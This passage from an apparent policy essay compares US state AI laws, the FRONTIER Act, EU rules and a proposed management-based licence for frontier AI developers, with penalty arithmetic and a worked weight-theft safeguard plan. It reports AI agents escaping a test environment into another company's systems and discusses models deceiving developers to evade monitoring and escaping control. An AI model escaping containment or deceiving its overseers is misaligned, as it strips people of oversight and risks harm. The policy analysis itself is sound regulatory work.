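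Filing is still somewhat useful because it gives each state a list of the firms it oversees, which the FDA lacked for seafood processors, and a source of money for staff. New York's new office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, can also write rules. Under the law, it may consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks, but developers would not have to wait for approval.

### How much the plan has to promise

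SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers, how it protects its models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's law requires slightly more, since the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law sets a threshold, a minimum safeguard or a number of tests.

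Suppose one developer's framework promises that outside experts will spend four weeks testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, while another's promises to use outside experts "where appropriate". Both have described their approach. If each then gives outside experts only three weeks, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The second might even skip outside testing and argue that it wasn't appropriate.

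A penalty for breaking promises gives developers a reason to make vague ones, just as a penalty for shelving plans can discourage firms from looking for hazards that are expensive to fix. A court or the Attorney General might decide that a very vague framework doesn't comply, since the laws also penalise failing to publish a "compliant document", but noncompliance is harder to prove the vaguer the criteria are.

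Publication, however, lets customers, journalists and rival companies compare frameworks, and a developer whose plan is obviously thinner than the others may be embarrassed into improving it. Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

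SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed something wrong would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

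An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. That seems right. SB 53's main strength as management regulation is that it makes a company's published commitments legally binding, but its main weakness is that the company chooses those commitments.

### How much a violation costs

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about every 26 minutes. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

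In the example of a developer deciding whether to delay a release for extra checks, the expected penalty for skipping them had to exceed $100 million. Under SB 53, even a developer certain to be caught would pay at most $1 million for a single violation. The total would be larger if a court counted each missed check or affected model as a separate violation, but the Act doesn't define how to count them. New York and Illinois raise the cap to $3 million for later violations, which is still far below $100 million.

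The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would matter more. At $1 million a day, the penalty for one continuing violation would reach $100 million after 100 days if the developer were certain to be caught from the first day. If the chance of being caught were one in two, the expected penalty would reach $100 million after 200 days. The European maximum of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for the developer with $20 billion in revenue, which would be enough to deter it if the chance of paying were greater than one in six. Courts and regulators seldom impose maximum fines, however, so these figures overstate the likely deterrent.

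The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. It could still influence companies through publicity, as the state laws partly do, but the decision model gives little reason to expect a firm to accept a large cost because of publicity alone.

### Would California have heard about the Hugging Face break-in?

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to state officials. California allows 15 days after discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

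The definition is narrow. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
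- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. No one is known to have been killed or injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, which seems to rule out SB 53's first three categories of reportable incident. The fourth might apply, but only if getting around isolation controls counts as using "deceptive techniques" against the developer and the incident showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued either way. The year's clearest warning about frontier developers' risk management may therefore not have been covered by the one provision of SB 53 meant to bring such warnings to the government's attention.

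The FRONTIER Act would remove the requirement of death or injury, so any "loss of control" of a frontier model would count as an incident. This definition is much better for a regulator that wants to learn from near misses, as chemical plants must. It would also produce more reports, some of them trivial, and the bill's definitions do not settle what losing control means.

SB 53 has a second reporting requirement that could have helped. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule. But the summary covers only what the company assessed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had missed the danger in their own test environments.

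### Europe asks for more and can stop a release

European law is stronger than the state laws on nearly every point except approval. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to take safety measures or withdraw the model from the market.

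The Code of Practice adds the management system. A company that signs its safety chapter writes a framework, gives the AI Office access to it, and commits to assessing four kinds of risk: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and agrees not to go ahead with a model that fails them. By the time it releases a model, it normally sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

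This report resembles the safety case for a North Sea platform, except that the company can release its model without waiting for anyone to accept the report. This avoids the backlog that delayed American chemical security plans. But if officials find a serious flaw, the public will already be using the model. Withdrawing a product that millions of people depend on is harder than refusing to approve one that hasn't been released, and the US experience with suspending meat plants suggests that officials will hesitate.

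Companies can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025. They must still meet the Act's duties and show by other means that they do.

### Who may change a plan

California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws let a developer change its framework at any time, but require it to review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

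The 30 days start when the developer changes its framework, so it can act first and explain later. For example, a company whose framework promises four weeks of outside testing could cut this to one week on 1 March and release a model on 8 March after only that week of testing. It could then publish the new framework by 31 March, explaining that four weeks had proved unnecessary. The company would have complied with the framework in force on the day of release, and the law doesn't define what counts as an adequate justification. A leading model typically stays at the top for seven weeks, so by 31 March it would be nearly halfway through that period.

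The law penalises the company only for hiding the change to its framework. If the old framework stayed on the website in the meantime, the company could face a claim that it had misled the public about its compliance. The summary it publishes with the model on 8 March must also describe the steps it took under the framework, so an attentive reader might notice that three weeks of testing had been dropped.

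In February 2026, several weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, and dropped a pledge to pause. If the pledge was part of Anthropic's framework under the Act, the company had to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it did not have to keep the pledge. If the pledge appeared only in a separate voluntary policy, the 30-day rule did not apply.

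There are reasonable arguments for letting companies revise their plans. Knowledge about these models changes quickly, so a plan that a company can't correct will soon be wrong. A developer that pauses alone may also lose its lead to a less careful competitor, and then keeping its pledge to pause might not make anyone safer. HSE gave up its three-year resubmission rule for offshore safety cases partly so that its staff could spend more time inspecting.

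These arguments support letting companies revise their plans, but they give little reason to tell outsiders about a weaker plan only after the company has acted on it. American chemical plants must review a significant change before making it, although they do the review themselves. Code signatories in Europe must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days of confirming it and explain what changed. They do not need the office's permission, but the notice comes early enough for an official to object while the change is new.

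### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would limit what a developer can write into its own plan. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks and would review them at least once a year. A developer could still change its plan if it explained the change within 30 days and the plan still met the minimum. The vague promise to use outside experts "where appropriate" might then fall short. The Act's effect would depend on these requirements, which nobody has written yet, and a later administration could weaken them, as EPA has proposed to do with its chemical accident rule.

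The bill also differs from the state laws in which companies it covers. A large frontier developer must have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that spent $2 billion over three years but had only $100 million in revenue would be covered, although it would be exempt from the main duties in all three states. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The bill's approach is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they spend, except that it covers only companies that have also trained a sufficiently large model.

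The bill would require an auditor to check each year that every large developer follows its framework. For very large developers, an independent verification organisation would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The two tasks need different skills, and the bill sensibly gives them to different reviewers. Developers would only have to register, but verifiers would need a licence, for which they would have to show that their methods are adequate and that they are independent of the AI industry.

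The verifiers would judge a model's risk acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. Suppose also that a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. A British offshore operator would have to install such a safeguard, because its cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The bill's definition of acceptable risk doesn't require it, because the model passes without it. The Under Secretary could require more by rule, but under the definition itself, developers benefit from estimating a model's benefits generously.

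### The emergency power

The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary would have to find in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, that would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. A verifier that concluded a model presented such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

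The Secretary's power to suspend a model is serious, but it works differently from a licence. A licence applicant has to show that it deserves permission, whereas under the bill a developer may operate unless the government shows that its model is dangerous. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. A company that stopped vetting its training environments and ignored its auditor would face daily fines, but the Secretary could suspend its model only by identifying a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Because such hazards are rare and hard to measure, convincing evidence may come very late.

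The power is narrow because a suspension could cost a company billions of dollars and cut off customers who depend on its models, and because a power without clear limits would invite political misuse. For the same reasons, the bill sends every order to Congress and allows appeals to the federal courts. It also makes this power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members proposed the same week. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a similar emergency power for the Department of Homeland Security and a requirement that developers stay able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models.

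Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, but none seems to have taken place. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's introduction and referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. The midterm elections then gave Democrats control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill, possibly without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

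The largest change concerns state law. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That could let a state go further than Congress, for instance by requiring approval of frameworks. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, expects Frank Pallone, a Democrat, to take over the committee that would handle it.

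### Proposals that would require permission

Several proposals go further and would make companies get permission first. They disagree about what an official should examine.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) suggested that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give a regulator powers to enforce the standards. One enforcement option was to require licences for releasing frontier models, and perhaps for developing them. The proposed standards were mostly about management. Developers would assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the model, base the release decision on the results, and monitor the model afterwards. The paper also warned that licensing could hinder innovation and help established companies, and considered it suitable only for the highest-risk activities.

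The closest of these to a management-based licence is a short framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in September 2023. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. Licensed companies would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The framework set no standard for how good these programmes had to be. An official could have licensed any company that had four well-written documents, as happened with many food plants' hazard plans, or refused a licence until the company showed that its staff followed them.

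The two senators later moved towards evaluating models. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer with poor internal controls could still do well in such a programme if its model performed well when tested.

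*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) also focuses on the model. It proposes that the developer of a very large model would need approval before the main training run and again before release. The regulator would decide on the basis of experiments, much as the FDA does for drugs. The first approval is more relevant to management-based regulation because there would be no model to test yet, so the regulator would have to judge the developer's plans, security and record.

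In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a framework based on charters, but she had not introduced it as a bill.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, is cautious about copying drug approval. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell list several ways in which frontier AI is a poor fit for it. A drug is a fixed compound with a stated dose and use, whereas it is hard to say where one AI model ends and another begins. Drug trials test for harms that scientists can define in advance, but nobody can list everything that might go wrong with a frontier model. A dangerous model can also harm people who never used it, unlike a bad drug, whose harms fall mostly on the people who take it. And many companies may modify and deploy a model after its developer releases it.

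Licensing a company's management would ease the first difficulty, because it is much simpler to identify which company holds a licence than which version of a model does. The second would remain and might get worse. A drug regulator can require a trial and read the results, but an official who judges an AI developer's plan has to decide whether its list of hazards is complete, even though both the official and the company may be unaware of what is missing.

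## How would a management-based licence for a frontier developer work?

The most detailed model for such a licence is in the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft that would license auditors rather than developers. An audit firm would submit a plan explaining how it would judge a developer's safeguards, check that the developer fixed any problems, and keep its own methods up to date. The Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could license the firm only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if the firm seriously departed from its plan or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Requiring developers to apply in the same way, with plans for managing their own models, would create a management-based licence.

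### Who would need one

A company's security team and its vetting of training environments serve every model it builds, so it makes sense to license the company rather than each model. But the proposals before Congress differ on which companies they would cover.

Anthropic's proposed rules would cover a start-up that has no revenue yet, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), they would apply to a developer of very large models once its annual AI revenue passed $500 million or its annual research budget passed $1 billion. The June draft would not cover the start-up, because it exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less. The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that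 the act applies to an operator offering a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system the year before.

Research spending is a better trigger for requiring a licence than revenue, because a model can be dangerous before the developer sells it. The Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. *Certified Safe* (2024) recommends regulating from early development onwards, partly because a model can be stolen before its release. It also lists unauthorised use inside the company as a major problem for any approval scheme. Developers should therefore need a licence before they start a very large training run.

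Many plants in the chemical security programme gave wrong estimates of how dangerous they were, which suggests that the licence trigger should be something outsiders can check. A regulator could check spending, for example, by comparing a developer's declared figure with its accounts and its cloud provider's invoices.

### What the application would contain

The application would consist mainly of a hazard analysis and a set of safeguards, much as in a HACCP plan. The regulator would also need evidence that the developer can carry out the plan. US meat plants produce such evidence during conditional inspection. A developer could apply its plan to a model it already runs and submit the results, including the checks that failed.

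The application should also show who can stop a release. Most listed companies use the Three Lines Model, which Schuett applies to AI developers. The teams that build and run the models are responsible for the risks, separate risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors who answer to the board check the work of both. Studies of other companies link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may be more willing to pay for it. An organisation chart doesn't show whether these roles work in practice, so the regulator should ask for cases in which the risk staff objected and what happened next. If a company has had none in two years, its risk staff are probably not objecting when they should.

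To avoid repeating the mistake with mercury in fish, the regulator could list hazards that every plan must cover and require each company to search for others. Each company would also report the hazards it dismissed and the safeguards it declined, so that officials could compare developers' lists.

### Stolen weights, in HACCP form

Such a plan might address theft of model weights, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The example below uses invented figures. It covers an unreleased model whose weights fill 2,000 gigabytes inside a secure computing cluster. Ordinary work sends about 20 gigabytes of data a day out of the cluster.

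| Step | Entry in the plan | What a regulator could check, and what rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | A hacker, an employee or an AI agent copies the weights | Judgement: has the company thought of every likely thief and route? |
| **Control point** | The one gateway through which data leaves the cluster | Partly checkable: inspectors can look for other exits but may miss one |
| **Limit** | 40 gigabytes a day | Checkable: the setting. Judgement: whether it is low enough |
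| **Monitoring** | A meter counts outgoing data and alerts security staff within a minute | Checkable: an inspector can send a large test file |
| **Corrective action** | The gateway closes at the limit; staff find the cause, replace passwords and report any theft to the government | Checkable: whether the gateway closes. Judgement: whether the investigation was thorough |
| **Verification** | Every three months an outside team tries to smuggle out a dummy file | Checkable: whether the test took place. Judgement: whether the team is as skilled as a real spy |
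| **Record** | Daily totals, alarms, test results and a list of everyone with access | Checkable: against a second meter that the company does not control |

The limit gives the company time to notice a theft. A thief who stayed within the daily allowance could take 20 gigabytes a day on top of the ordinary traffic, so copying the whole file would take 100 days. If the thief could first compress the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, copying it would take 25 days. Anyone can check the 40-gigabyte limit in the gateway's settings, but whether the company would notice the theft within 25 days is a matter of judgement.

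Corrective action has to come sooner here than in a juice plant, which can hold back every bottle it has filled since the last good reading. A developer can't recall a stolen copy, so the gateway has to close long before a complete copy has left, and 40 gigabytes is only 2% of the file.

The 40-gigabyte limit would be useless once the company offered the model to the public. A billion two-kilobyte replies a day come to 2,000 gigabytes, as much as the weights, so a thief could hide the weights in ordinary traffic. The company would need another control, such as a gateway that passes only text and caps how much each customer can receive. A regulator that applied the 40-gigabyte limit to every system would have to either exempt the public service or shut it down.

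A company could pass an audit of every checkable entry in its plan and still have its model weights stolen through a maintenance connection that nobody listed. Food plants' plans also failed most often at this step, the hazard analysis. The regulator should therefore spend its experts' time on the hazards and control points, and leave checking the meters and logs to auditors.

### Principles first, rules later

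A licence could set a broad principle, such as "adequate security", or a specific rule, such as which gateway a developer must use. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, place these on a spectrum. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make a developer's obligations clearer, but they encourage box-ticking and go out of date, whereas broad principles adapt better. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles and turning more of the requirements into rules over time. Meanwhile, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and the regulator's expertise would be built up urgently.

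Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions. After the incidents of 2026, several seem sound, including that the risks are poorly understood and that developers' incentives differ from the public's. The weakest is that regulators are better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. In food safety and chemical security, officials found assessment very hard. The regulator therefore needs to have its experts in place before it starts judging plans against principles. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong, so a government unwilling to pay for expertise should probably start with more rules.

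*Management-Based Regulation* describes a useful middle step, in which the binding rule stays general and the agency publishes more specific guidance that firms may depart from. For example, a licence might first require developers to isolate models during dangerous tests. The regulator could then publish the methods that worked and make a method compulsory once its value was clear. Schuett and colleagues allow for some rules from the beginning. A rule that internet access be blocked by default, with a check before every test, is probably ready now.

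The June draft would end the Commerce Department's power to write rules on developers' frameworks three years after enactment. This timing is backwards, because the department would have to write the rules when it knew least.

### Approving the plan or filing it

Coglianese and Lazer thought that approving plans in advance made sense in difficult cases if the agency could afford it, and an agency licensing ten developers could. Suppose that reviewing each developer's plan takes six specialists three months, or 15 years of staff time for all ten, and that reviewing changes takes another ten years. Twenty-five specialists at $500,000 each would cost $12.5 million a year, an eighth of what the June draft would authorise for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Finding 25 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them, since the developers would want to hire them too.

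Approving each model separately would be slower than approving a company's plan. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. A leading AI model typically stays ahead of its competitors for less than a third of that time. If the regulator has already approved the company's plan, the company can immediately release a model that stays within the plan's limits, filing a report the same day.

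The drawback is that no official examines most models before release. *Certified Safe* proposes closer scrutiny, in which the regulator and the developer agree during training on requirements for the model and on experiments that would show it meets them. The paper lists designing reliable experiments among the main obstacles. A reasonable compromise would be for the regulator to individually examine only each company's first model to cross a new danger threshold, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon.

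Existing developers would also need time to comply. The fixed deadline that British offshore operators faced is a better model than the open-ended queue for US chemical plants. To avoid pressure to accept weak plans near the deadline, the AI regulator could grant a conditional licence that lists each missing safeguard and the date it is due. Many chemical plants missed such dates without facing an enforcement order, so permission for the activity that needs the safeguard should lapse automatically if the developer misses the date.

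### Changes to an approved plan

US chemical plants review their own significant changes in advance. An AI licence could also involve the regulator, depending on how a change affects a safeguard. A developer that strengthened a safeguard would only have to record the change. One that replaced a safeguard with another it considered equally good would notify the regulator and wait, say, ten working days for an objection. One that wanted to weaken a safeguard would need the regulator's approval first.

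Under the plan for stolen weights, the developer would only have to log a reduction in the daily limit to 30 gigabytes. It would need approval to raise the limit to 80, because a thief could then copy the file in 33 days instead of 100. Developers would have a reason to describe doubtful changes as equally good, so the regulator would have to check a sample of those notices. In an emergency, such as a leaking gateway, the developer should act immediately and report the next day.

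The June draft requires a new report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is deployed. Deployment means making the model available to third parties, so giving agents inside the company more access would probably not count, even though the break-ins of 2026 happened during the companies' own tests.

### Inspection, records and renewal

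How often inspectors should visit depends on what they are checking. *Management-Based Regulation* points out that an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a firm has installed refrigeration, but an inspector may need to be there almost all the time to confirm that staff keep surfaces clean. At a frontier developer, an inspector could check the layout of the secure cluster once a year. Safety filters need daily checks, but nobody has to be on site to do them. The regulator could require an automatic signal that stops when the filters do, which would have exposed Anthropic's eleven-month gap within a day.

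Under the June draft, licensed verifiers would audit whether developers follow their plans, as news accounts described, and would also judge whether the plans are adequate. They would send their reports to the Director, and if new information overturned an earlier finding, they would have seven days to report it. The Director could order an extra audit after a serious incident. These provisions would suit a licence well. However, when companies share information with the Center for its general research and standards work, the draft would bar any government from using it to regulate the activity concerned. That may encourage companies to be open, but it would not suit a licence, because a licensing office would have to be able to act on what it learned.

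Inspectors had recorded the dirt at the Boar's Head plant for years, but information alone did not help. The licence should therefore specify how many repeated failures trigger a full review.

Regular renewals took up too much staff time at HSE, but an AI regulator with ten developers on two-year licences would handle only five a year. It could focus on each developer's record since the last approval, including how often a limit tripped, which promised fixes are late and whether a near miss exposed a hazard missing from the plan.

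The licensing law also has to stay in force. The chemical security programme's inspections ended when its legal authority expired. The June draft's duties for developers would begin a year after enactment and end two years later, unless Congress renewed them. If two-year licences followed the same timetable, the law would expire just as the first licences came up for renewal.

### Fines, suspension and a $65 billion company

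Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. If a licence required a company this size to adopt a safeguard that delayed a new model by 30 days and reduced revenue by 5% over that time, the delay would cost about $267 million (30 × $178 million × 0.05).

Under the June draft, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day. Thirty days of one violation would cost $30 million, so even if the government were certain to catch it, the company would still come out $237 million ahead in revenue by skipping the safeguard. The fine would exceed the company's gain in profit only if it kept less than about 11% of the revenue the safeguard would have lost it. The same fine would deter a smaller developer. If the safeguard reduced revenue by 5%, $1 million a day would exceed the gain from skipping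 it for any company with annual revenue below about $7.3 billion.

The draft would also let the Attorney General ask a court to order compliance. A court order could eventually force the company to install the safeguard, but if the case took two months, the company would already have had its early release.

The possibility of suspension changes the company's financial calculation. The table assumes that the new model brings in the 5% of revenue at stake, and shows how likely the company must think each sanction is before skipping the safeguard becomes unprofitable.

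| Sanction | Cost to the company | Chance needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fines for one violation, 30 days | $30 million | Too small even if certain |
| Maximum fines for ten violations at once, 30 days | $300 million | About 9 in 10 |
| New model frozen for 60 days | $534 million | 1 in 2 |
| All models suspended for 30 days | $5.3 billion | 1 in 20 |

In theory, suspending everything is by far the strongest deterrent, because even a small chance of it is enough to deter a company. But the company has to believe that the regulator would do it. FSIS was reluctant to keep even meat plants suspended, and far more people would notice the loss of a popular AI model than the closure of one plant.

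The company's spending commitments would add to the pressure. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in favour of licensing, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. Spread evenly, the part it can't cancel is about $114 million a day, which the company would owe even with no revenue. The regulator would have to consider whether a long suspension might bankrupt the company.

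The US government recently stopped two of a frontier developer's models. Anthropic halted access to them on 12 June 2026 because of export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes the models as the company's most advanced. Anthropic's reported revenue was still above $65 billion a year by the end of July, so it could evidently survive a partial suspension of under three weeks.

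This shows that Washington can stop a model and is sometimes willing to. It is weaker evidence of what a safety regulator would do, because export controls are a national security power. The administration had also barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, and a company in that position might reasonably worry about giving officials another way to close it down.

Anthropic's draft bill would let a federal judge halt a model, but only at the Commerce Department's request and only over an imminent risk of catastrophe. Requiring a judge is a good protection against political misuse. But a missing safeguard will rarely create an imminent risk of catastrophe, so the company in the example could skip it without risking suspension. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want a power to block models, along with a duty of care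 for AI companies.

The 60-day freeze on a new model is a better everyday sanction. Officials would be more likely to use it because existing customers would keep their service, and the law could make it automatic when a company misses the deadline for a licence condition. The regulator would need a judge's approval to extend the freeze or to act against models already in use. If the company thought it had less than an even chance of being caught, the freeze would have to be longer or inspections better.

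### Objections

Licensing favours companies that can afford it. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is under 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $65 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is more plausible for the largest developers than for a newcomer just above the threshold. Flat fines make the imbalance worse. Setting fines as a share of revenue would help, as would deadlines for the regulator's decisions and published examples of safeguards it has accepted. Established companies would keep some advantage, but the licence would be a small part of what keeps newcomers out, because they also have to compete with a company that has reportedly committed half a trillion dollars to computing.

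Capture is a bigger danger, because a regulator with ten licensees will get to know them very well. The companies are already helping to write the rules, as Anthropic's draft bill shows. Funding is another weak point, since the June draft would let the Center charge large developers fees to cover its costs. If ten companies paid equally and only licence holders had to pay, refusing one licence would cost the regulator a tenth of that income. Every covered company should therefore owe the fee whether or not it gets a licence. The draft would also guard against capture by letting state attorneys general receive the incident and audit reports and sue developers themselves. A company would then have to win over dozens of officials instead of one office, although it might also face inconsistent demands.

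Courts may be reluctant to punish a company for breaching a standard as vague as "adequate security". Plan approval partly solves this, because the approved plan becomes a condition of the licence. A judge may not know what adequate security is, but can easily see that the gateway's limit was 80 gigabytes when the licence allowed 40. The law would have to state clearly that breaching the plan is itself a violation, because a court stopped the USDA from acting on *Salmonella* tests alone after finding that its statute did not support doing so. Vagueness would remain a problem when the regulator refused a licence, because the regulator would have to defend its view of what was adequate. Published guidance and written reasons would make that easier.

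The most serious objection is that officials would be approving plans that nobody knows to be adequate. A licence could then do harm by reassuring people, as the "superior" rating of the melon farm did. To limit this harm, a licence should not protect the company from lawsuits, and when the regulator approves a plan, it should also publish what it could not establish.

When the regulator is unsure, it could also grant a narrow permission first, for example by allowing a company to use a new model only internally and with a few agents, then widen it as evidence comes in. This works for hazards that grow with use, such as criminals misusing a public service. It works much less well for theft or escape of the model, because a single failure in a small trial could be enough to cause the harm. For those hazards the regulator would have to decide whether the company should have the model at all,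 and even a well-run company's plan might not contain the answer.
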